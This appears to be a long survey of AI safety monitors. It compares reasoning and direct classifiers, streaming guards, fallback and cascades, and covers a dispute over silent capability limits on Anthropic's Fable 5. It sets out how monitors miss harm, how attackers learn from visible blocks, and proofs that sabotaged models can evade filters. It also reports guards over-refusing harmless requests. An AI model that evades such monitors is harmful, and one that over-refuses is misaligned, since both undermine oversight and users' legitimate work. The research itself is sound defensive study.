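*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also found that monitors trained to reason needed only a fraction of the training data to compete with monitors trained on labels alone. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text, images, video and audio, once with written critiques and once with labels only. The critiques raised F1 by 1.5 points on text and 2.1 on audio.

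The difference was clearer when the harm came from a combination of inputs. The words "I want to fly" and a photograph of someone standing on a roof are each harmless, but together they may suggest a suicide risk. Zhu and colleagues tested three such combinations. Training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the untrained base model on two of them, while training with critiques improved accuracy on all three. This is probably the best evidence that learning from reasoning helps with harder judgments, although such cases don't arise for most text-only monitors.

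### The same data without the reasoning

The comparison with Llama Guard 3 can't show that reasoning made GuardReasoner better, because the two models also had different training data. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on only the labels from the same four datasets. At 8 billion parameters, its average F1 was 67.5, against 84.0 for the full method. But nearly all of that gap came from detecting harmful prompts and refusals. On detecting harmful answers, the task that matters most for an output monitor, the label-only version scored 79.8 and GuardReasoner 81.0.

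The label-only version also did worse than another label-only version that was trained on just one of the four datasets and averaged 78.9. More data shouldn't normally lower a classifier's score by 11 points, so something probably went wrong in combining the datasets or their labels.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a more careful comparison on GuardReasoner's training set of 127,465 examples. Na trained one version of each model to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Na trained each version three times, using the same data and training schedule for both.

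| Model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The Llama result is the most important because reasoning made no measurable difference there. The label-only Llama also scored almost seven points higher than the label-only model of the same size in the GuardReasoner study, which is further evidence that the earlier baseline was weak. Na puts less weight on the T5 result because T5 may be bad at producing a verdict after writing a long text.

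LeanGuard is an encoder, a kind of model that reads the whole text in one pass and outputs labels without generating any text. It needs about a hundredth of the computing power of the 1.24-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. Its higher score shows that a small direct classifier can be good enough for these benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that encoders are better, because LeanGuard is also a newer model with different pretraining. It still scored 80.6 after Na deliberately corrupted 30% of its training labels.

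Na also looked into why the reasoning made so little difference. When the reasoning monitor rewrote its reasoning from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, because sound reasoning should also reach the same conclusion each time. In a more informative test, Na trained a simple linear readout to recover the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The readout's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end, so the model seems to have reached its verdict before it wrote out the reasoning.

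### Recall when few false alarms are allowed

A large service can't accept many false alarms, and a monitor with a good F1 score can still catch very few harmful answers when its false-positive rate has to be low.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and ran it with and without reasoning. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful texts but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the false-positive rate held to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of harmful texts, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

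The reasoning version did especially badly on model answers. Across five test sets of answers, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was at most 8.4%, and it was zero on two of the sets. But reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the worse monitor for this kind of service.

Na found a similar gap. At the same limit, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and a reasoning monitor had a recall of 10.1%. The two were different kinds of model, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

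### Why written reasoning makes thresholds hard to set

The monitor's score is usually the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" as its verdict. For a borderline text, a direct classifier might give 0.6. A reasoning monitor writes its argument first, and the verdict has to follow from it. If it has just explained why the text breaks the policy, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next, and the score may be 0.99 even though the text is borderline.

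Chegini and colleagues traced this by stopping the reasoning after each word and recording the score. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over many false positives also rose steadily. This seems to conflict with Na's finding that the verdict is fixed from the start, but the two studies used different models and measured the verdict differently, and Chegini and colleagues averaged only over cases that ended in a mistake. Reasoning may cause some of a model's errors even if it leaves most verdicts unchanged.

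In a made-up example, a reasoning monitor judges 1,000 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones. It gives 77 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones a score of about 0.99, and everything else a score near 0. The developer can accept only 10 false positives, so it has to raise the threshold until 30 of those 40 harmless exchanges fall below it. If the tiny differences between scores near 0.99 are random, about three quarters of the 77 harmful exchanges fall below it too, and recall drops from 77% to about 19%. A direct classifier may make more mistakes, but many of them have middling scores, and a higher threshold removes those first.

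Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the harmless exchanges are still mixed in with the harmful ones. Chegini and colleagues tried three other remedies:

- They asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. The word probabilities had given 16.8% and 30.6%.
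- They told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one dataset this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct judgments still did better overall.
- They averaged the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without. In tests on detecting made-up claims, the average generally did at least as well as the better of the two runs.

Averaging looks the most promising, though the developer has to pay for both runs. Voting over several rounds of reasoning would cost even more. If only about 5% of verdicts change on a second attempt, most votes would be unanimous, and most scores would still fall at the two ends of the scale.

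Reasoning did help, however, on a dataset of questions about COVID-19, where the task was to spot unsupported claims. Again at a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false-positive rate was only 2.4% even at the default threshold, and overconfidence does little harm if the monitor is rarely wrong about harmless text. A reasoning model much stronger than those in the safety tests, which had at most 32 billion parameters, might make similarly few false positives when checking for harmful content.

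### Reasoning without writing it out

Some researchers have tried to keep what a model learns from reasoning but avoid the long wait. In latent reasoning, the model at each step feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. After a few steps, it gives the verdict.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a monitor called CoLaGuard to write GuardReasoner's reasoning, then replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages. The finished monitor takes six latent steps. It matched GuardReasoner's F1, ran 12.9 times as fast and used 22.4 times fewer tokens.

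Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, a different group from the one behind GuardReasoner, started from the GuardReasoner models and let the monitor stop early on easy cases. The 8-billion-parameter version needed fewer than two latent steps on average. They measured several monitors of about that size under the same conditions:

| Monitor | Method | F1 on harmful answers | Time to verdict |
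|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Direct | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting | Direct | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| ThinkGuard | Verdict first, explanation afterwards | 79.5 | 38 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning first | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard | Latent reasoning | 81.7 | 59 ms |
| RealGuard | Latent reasoning | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner's own paper reports only 36 ms per query, presumably the total time for many queries run at once, divided by the number of queries. The 792 ms figure is closer to the delay a user would notice.

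On harmful answers, the latent monitors are less than half a point ahead of Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason. RealGuard's advantage is larger when the other two tasks are included. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues further trained GuardReasoner's models in three ways. At 8 billion parameters, the average F1 was 85.0 with latent reasoning, 83.6 with written reasoning and 83.0 with direct verdicts. At 3 billion, direct verdicts did slightly better than written reasoning, 83.0 to 82.8. Written reasoning and direct verdicts were less than a point apart at every size, which fits Na's result. However, all three versions began as models that had already learned to reason, so the direct one may have kept some of the benefit.

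RealGuard can also explain its verdict when a reviewer asks, in about a quarter of a second. A language model judge accepted 87.7% of the largest version's explanations, but it also accepted 83.8% of explanations written from the conversation alone, without access to the monitor's internal state. An acceptable explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the monitor reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision.

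### Whether the benchmarks are a fair test

The evidence against reasoning comes mostly from short texts and simple questions. LeanGuard matched the smallest GuardReasoner while reading at most 512 tokens of each exchange. A single linear measure of its internal representation scored a harmful example above a harmless one 92.6% of the time. Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and expects reasoning to help where a policy has several interacting rules or the monitor has to look something up. Rules for misuse can be like this. Under Anthropic's scheme for cyber work, for example, whether to block help with finding a flaw depends partly on whether other models can already find it.

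Many of the labels are also wrong. Liu and colleagues had three people recheck a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors on the benchmarks. After the corrections, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than a point. The method favours GuardReasoner, because the reviewers rechecked only its errors and could see its explanations. But if corrections can move a score by nearly nine points, a one-point lead on the original labels doesn't mean much.

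The benchmarks also keep the policy fixed. A monitor trained on one set of labels is tested on much the same definition of harm, so the benchmarks don't measure the main advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is that it can work from a policy supplied with the request. Some indirect evidence suggests this matters. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored an F1 of 82.9 when given OpenAI's own policies. The largest GuardReasoner scored 72.0, although it easily beat Llama Guard 3 on other datasets. The set-ups differ, but a likely reason is that GuardReasoner was trained on a somewhat different definition of harm and had no access to OpenAI's.

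Still, a monitor can read a policy without writing out its reasoning. Llama Guard, for example, applies its list of hazards and gives a label directly. OpenAI believes that reasoning helps a model apply policies it hasn't seen before, but its published comparison doesn't include a direct classifier, so it can't confirm this. A good test would give both kinds of monitor newly written policies and measure their recall at a low false-positive rate for each policy. Liu and colleagues say they have not yet tested changing policies.

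For now, the choice depends mostly on how stable the policy is. If a developer has a stable policy and tens of thousands of good examples, a direct classifier costs less to run and is probably easier to hold to a low false-positive rate. If the policy is new or changes every few weeks, the developer can deploy a reasoning monitor before collecting the examples. It is safest to use the reasoning monitor only on exchanges that a cheaper check has already flagged, because a false-positive rate of several percent may be tolerable on that small share of traffic. The developer can later train a classifier on the reviewed cases.

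### Whether a monitor can be weaker than the model it watches

The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic run on every exchange have to cost much less than the policy model, which usually makes them less capable. This isn't always a problem, since judging an answer can be easier than writing it. On OpenAI's test with several policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did as well as the far more capable gpt-5-thinking. But a capable policy model may understand things that the monitor doesn't. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap inside a single model, which can understand kinds of text that its safety training never covered. A separate, smaller monitor could have the same gap or a wider one.

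In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that the gap can't be closed in some cases. Their first theorem is about filters that read prompts. Roughly, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

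The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers generally believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also depends on the filter having less computing time than the model, too little to uncover a harmful request that the model can uncover.

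The result is stronger if the model and the attacker share a secret key. It then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical algorithm, and requires a weaker assumption. But the model must cooperate with the attacker, so the result applies more to sabotaged models than to ordinary misuse.

The theorem on output filters is more relevant here. By this theorem, for any language model there can be another model, about equally fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the answer and has more computing time than the model. The theorem relies on the same assumption about puzzles, and also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult whatever determines that an output is harmful. In the proof, an "oracle" determines this, and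 it stands for what happens when someone acts on the output in the real world.

That condition limits what the theorem means for misuse. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Clear instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because a person can read and follow them, and a monitor with enough knowledge of chemistry can read them too. The theorem is more worrying for outputs whose effects are hard to foresee, such as the paper's example of a cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client.

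The theorems also prove only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct for the first theorem behaves in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have turned out to be real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

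They conclude from this that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that filters that work only from the outside can't make a system safe. They also ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would still use the untrusted model. For misuse protection, a reasonable answer is that the monitor only needs to be good at judging, and it's useful even if it sometimes fails, as long as it catches some of the harmful answers that the policy model doesn't refuse. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use the model's internals, such as activation probes.

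Villa and colleagues, who are more optimistic about dividing the work, treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate requirements and prove that a system can meet both through separate modules. But the developer still has to build a module that reliably detects harm, which Ball and colleagues show can be impossible.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) put filters with limited computing power around a range of open and hosted models and tested them on adversarial prompts, some from cybersecurity scenarios. Giving the filter more computing power reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter.

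## What the monitor reads, when it acts and what follows a flag

After choosing a monitor, a developer has to decide which text to give it, whether it should wait for the complete answer, and what the system should do after a flag. These decisions can change the number of false alarms as much as the choice of model does.

### Prompt, answer or whole exchange

A monitor that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the policy model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. While building monitors for Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) compared public test sets and found that the harmfulness labels were less consistent for prompts than for answers. They suspect that some test sets label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label any risky prompt as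 harmful.

A monitor that reads only the answer judges what the user would receive, but it can miss harm that is clear only alongside the question. For example, it could not judge "The second one, at a lower temperature" without knowing what the user asked.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's later classifiers, describes one that first scores the prompt alone. As the policy model writes, the classifier takes in new tokens in batches and evaluates them together with everything that came before. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each batch. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier for this without special training.

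The older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair. Testers also found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may come from model size, because the older system used a smaller model to read answers.

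The monitor may also need to read more than the conversation. On Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the checks cover everything the policy model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A user can therefore trigger a block by uploading a document without knowing what is in it.

### OutGuard and over-refusal

A guard that judges prompts will block a harmful request even when the policy model would have refused it. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) tested a guard, OutGuard, that learns to judge by the answer instead. They worked with models that accept images as well as text. OutGuard treats a case as unsafe only if the policy model gives a harmful answer, so refusals and warnings count as safe whatever the prompt.

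OutGuard reads the policy model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Li and Zhan built it in three steps:

1. Five language models voted on whether each answer in the training data was harmful.
2. Li and Zhan trained a small classifier for each layer. Often only a few tokens make an answer harmful, so each classifier also learned which tokens to give the most weight.
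3. They kept the classifiers that did well on separate validation data. In use, these classifiers vote on each case.

They also took LoD, an existing guard, and retrained it on OutGuard's examples and labels. These are the results with LLaVA 1.6 as the policy model:

| Guard | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| LoD, original | 0.3% | 62.5% |
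| LoD, retrained | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Retraining LoD removed most of its false blocks, so the new examples and labels probably matter more than OutGuard's design. With Qwen 3.5 as the policy model, false blocks fell from 63.9% to 13.0%, and the retrained guard still missed only 0.3% of harmful answers. On LLaVA, however, it missed many more harmful answers than before.

Reading the answer does not by itself make a monitor accurate. ProGuard, which examines finished answers but was not trained on these examples, blocked 65% of harmless answers on LLaVA and missed 19% of harmful ones.

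The improvement for users is probably smaller than it looks in the table. If a guard blocks a harmful request that the policy model would have refused, the block counts as an error in the test, but the user gets a refusal either way. Results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, are closer to what legitimate users would notice. Li and Zhan call blocks by the guard "over-refusal". On XSTest, OutGuard's over-refusal rate was still 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5, compared with 71% to 100% for the other guards.

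### Why it is hard to judge an unfinished answer

A monitor that waits for the complete answer has the most context, but many systems avoid the wait by streaming the answer (showing it as the model writes it). The monitor then has to judge each token, batch or sentence as it arrives.

Training a monitor to judge an answer before it is complete is difficult because the labels usually describe the whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph about vaccines, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. That exchange is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If the developer applies those labels to every token, the monitor learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful, even though the paragraph is harmless.

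Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving some tokens more weight in training. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is the classifier's score at token *t*, with higher scores meaning more harmful, the weight of that token is

*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z<sub>s</sub>*/τ),

where the sum runs over the tokens in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the classifier can rate the vaccine paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident "harmful" score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. This matches what happens in use, where one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

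Zhao and colleagues labeled individual tokens instead. They cut off harmful answers after each token and had several language models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large language model also judged the text so far to be unsafe. The second test was necessary because models sometimes continue an innocent beginning with something harmful.

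Frequent checks also give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. If it had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag at each token, it would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real rate would be lower, but the problem does show up in tests. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several monitors after every sentence and counted a false positive if a monitor flagged a harmless answer at any point. On their own test set, the version of Qwen3Guard built for complete answers had an F1 of 95.3 when used that way, but it flagged 45% of harmless answers when it ran after every sentence. The streaming version flagged 13%.

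### Averaging scores over several tokens

Averaging scores across tokens reduces false flags from isolated high scores. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training. Suppose the system flags and stops an answer when the average rises above 0. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25 and the answer continues. If all 16 score +2, the system stops the answer, even though no single score reaches +8.

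In production, the classifier keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores. On a set of recorded jailbreaks, averaging and the weighting described above each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it the most. Qwen3Guard uses a simpler rule, flagging an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe.

Averaging delays the flag slightly. If the scores jump from −4 to +4 when the harmful part begins, a 16-token average rises above 0 only at the ninth harmful token. The delay rarely matters for a long set of instructions, but it could if the harmful part is a single name or number.

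### How well streaming guards do

Zhao and colleagues measured how much worse Qwen3Guard performs when it judges an answer before it is complete. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. They also had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the streaming version's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases.

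It did worse on 569 examples that included the policy model's chain of thought, which tends to be long and informal. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time in these examples.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) found in a sample of 300 answers that Qwen3Guard's streaming version tended to step in before any unsafe content appeared. Stepping in early does little harm when the answer is about to become dangerous, but the guard may be reacting to keywords, in which case it would also stop harmless answers on the same subjects.

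Yu and colleagues' monitor, SentGuard, checks an answer after each sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and falsely flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a general chatbot, although ordinary traffic contains much less sensitive material than these test sets. On one test set, training on unfinished answers raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

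### Holding text back or withdrawing it

A streaming monitor slows the answer down only if it takes longer to check one piece than the policy model takes to write the next. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 23.7 milliseconds per token for a guard that checks 64 answers at once. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 99.2 milliseconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and 9.8 for one with 8 billion. The set-ups differ, but on these figures HaloGuard could easily keep up with the larger model and would more than double the smaller one's time per token.

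Yu and colleagues simulated three ways of checking an answer of 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with a guard that needs 36 milliseconds per check:

| Method | Delay added to generation | Can the user see unchecked text? |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the finished answer | 36 ms | Yes, unless the system hides the answer until the end |
| Stop writing during each check | 576 ms | No |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second, 102.5 ms at 320 | No |

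With the third method, the system keeps each piece in a buffer until the guard approves it. The user sees the first sentence slightly late but hardly notices the checks after that.

A reasoning monitor is too slow to check an answer repeatedly while it is being written. GuardReasoner takes 792 milliseconds per verdict, so 16 checks would take almost 13 seconds, while a policy model writing 80 tokens per second would finish the answer in two seconds. A developer can instead run such a monitor once at the end or, as *PGuard* (2026) allows, only on content that a faster guard has flagged.

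While the reasoning monitor is working, the system can hold the text back or keep showing it and withdraw it later. Holding it back makes a user whose answer was falsely flagged wait about a second. Showing it avoids the wait but lets a user copy a harmful answer before it disappears. Anthropic's API can return a refusal after part of an answer has gone out. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer, but someone attempting misuse has no reason to do so. Holding text back is therefore better for answers about weapons or exploits. Withdrawing it may be enough for insults or graphic content, where the main aim is to protect the reader.

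### What the system can do after a flag

How the system responds to a flag determines how much a legitimate user loses from a false positive and how much an attacker learns from a correct flag.

| Response | What the user learns | What an adaptive attacker learns | Effect of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | That the system blocked the request, and sometimes why | That the attempt failed | No answer |
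| Visible fallback | That a different model answered | That the attempt failed | A weaker answer |
| Undisclosed limit | Nothing | Little, without a full-strength answer to compare | A worse answer that the user may trust |
| Record for review | Nothing at the time | Nothing until the developer acts | Extra work for reviewers |

Recording doesn't stop the answer, so it suits harms that build up over many requests better than those that a single answer can cause.

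Explaining why a request was blocked helps both legitimate users and attackers. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". A programmer can then rephrase the request or apply for verified access, but an attacker also learns which classifier to evade.

The system can also discard flagged text and try again. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CARE, which holds back 40 tokens at a time. If the guard flags them, the policy model is asked to write a safer continuation, with up to five attempts. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Because the policy model still writes the replacement, a jailbreak that works on it may affect the new attempt too.

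Under fallback, the replacement model depends on the subject of the request. In October 2026, flagged biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive cyber techniques went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation so they can edit the message.

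On the API, developers have to turn fallback on. If a flag comes in the middle of a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text already written. If the answer isn't streamed, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the weaker model starts over.

One false flag can affect more than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. With fallback on, the API sends later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour after the switch, which avoids paying for attempts the classifier would probably block again. For older models without fallback, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or the refusals will continue.

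### The dispute over undisclosed limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8. The announcement didn't mention the limits that would silently weaken Fable 5's answers about frontier model development, which includes building the infrastructure to train large language models and designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic disclosed these limits only in the system card.

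According to the original wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break that rule were the ones it least wanted to help.

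Many researchers objected to the restriction and the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the restriction "secret sabotage".

Because of the secrecy, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the task was hard or Anthropic had weakened the model. The LessWrong post describes safety researchers who were very reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't work out whether their projects would trigger the limits. The policy could therefore affect far more people than the 0.03% figure suggests.

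There is also a reasonable argument for secrecy. Automated attacks often try many prompts and use each result to choose the next. An attacker who sees a block knows that the prompt failed, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to interpret. Anthropic gave a similar reason in a statement on 11 June, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Hidden ones could be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with few false positives.

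The protection this gives depends on whether attackers can recognise a weakened answer. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected a well-funded group to learn the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full-strength work would find this difficult. Neither had test results.

Another question in the post is why Anthropic didn't use hidden limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons if they work better. One likely reason is that hidden limits can mislead people doing legitimate work. If the model secretly held back while checking software for flaws, a defender might conclude the software was safe.

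Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It made the fallback visible and had the API return a reason for each refusal. Goldman reports that the company warned users to expect more false positives. Soon after, one LessWrong commenter's request was moved to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice.

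By September, Anthropic had listed frontier model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. If its measurements are right, Anthropic took about three months to make the visible version precise.

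## Keeping the cost down by checking most traffic cheaply

A monitor about as capable as the policy model can double the cost of running the service if it checks every exchange, even though nearly all exchanges are harmless. Developers avoid this with a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trace the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which discarded most candidates with a simple test and used its computing power on the rest.

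### The cost of two stages

Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of running the second, and *e* the escalation rate, which is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. The average cost per exchange is

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average (0.333 / 0.433), matching the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

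Most of the money therefore goes to the cheap first-stage model, because it runs on every exchange. Halving the escalation rate would reduce the total cost by only 12%, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce it by 38%. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, this cascade would still cost a third as much as running the second stage on everything. To save much more, a developer needs a first stage that costs almost nothing to run.

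The formula also shows how a developer can afford a reasoning monitor. Suppose the monitor costs 20 units per exchange. Running it on all traffic would cost 46 times as much as the two-stage cascade. If it runs as a third stage and checks only 1% of the exchanges that reach the second stage, it adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.02 units, which raises the total from 0.433 to 0.453.

### Why the first stage can over-flag but can't afford to miss

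A monitor that blocks whatever it flags has to keep false alarms very rare. The first stage of a cascade can raise more of them because it only passes flagged exchanges to a second stage. A false alarm then uses some computing power and perhaps causes a short delay, but the user still gets the answer if the second stage clears it. Anthropic's two-stage cascade escalated about 10% of traffic but refused only 0.036%, or about one in 280 of the escalated exchanges. If the first stage had blocked everything it flagged, users would have lost about 10% of all answers.

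Misses are more serious, because the second stage never sees an exchange that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches a share *r*<sub>2</sub> of those, then

recall of the cascade = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>.

If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% overall. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. The developer can't measure *r*<sub>2</sub> by testing the second stage alone, because in the cascade it sees only the harmful exchanges that the first stage flagged, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

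Developers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of the examples in their internal red-teaming data. This protects well against attacks that resemble those examples, but a new kind of attack might score too low to reach the second stage.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule, with two thresholds. The system allows exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the larger model. This avoids a second check on the most suspicious exchanges, but if the first stage scores a harmless exchange above the upper threshold, nothing corrects the mistake.

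### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI built a two-tier monitoring system for ChatGPT agent, with a reasoning model as the second tier. The first tier is a fast classifier that only decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, the reasoning model decides which category of OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system scans all of the agent's traffic, covering user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

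OpenAI published separate test results for each tier:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to detect | Biology, as opposed to other subjects | Help with weapons or risky dual-use work, as opposed to other biology |
| Test set | Exchanges resembling production traffic | Deliberately difficult exchanges |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but the tests don't support using this as the share of harmful answers the system catches. The first recall was measured on all biology, most of it harmless, and dangerous biology may be easier or harder to recognise as biology. The second was measured on a set that includes jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk research, so recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher.

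False positives from the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor also affect users differently. About a quarter of what the classifier escalates isn't about biology, which wastes some of the reasoning model's time. But when the reasoning monitor wrongly flags an answer, the user doesn't receive it. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses, because the company accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

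Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content, whereas OpenAI's checks whether an exchange is about a particular subject. A subject is probably easier to recognise, and a developer can label training data for it without deciding what counts as harmful. But a topic filter also escalates harmless questions on the subject. On a general chatbot, where perhaps 3% of exchanges are about biology, a biology filter would escalate about 4% of traffic. On a service for biology students, it would escalate nearly everything, and the cascade would save almost nothing.

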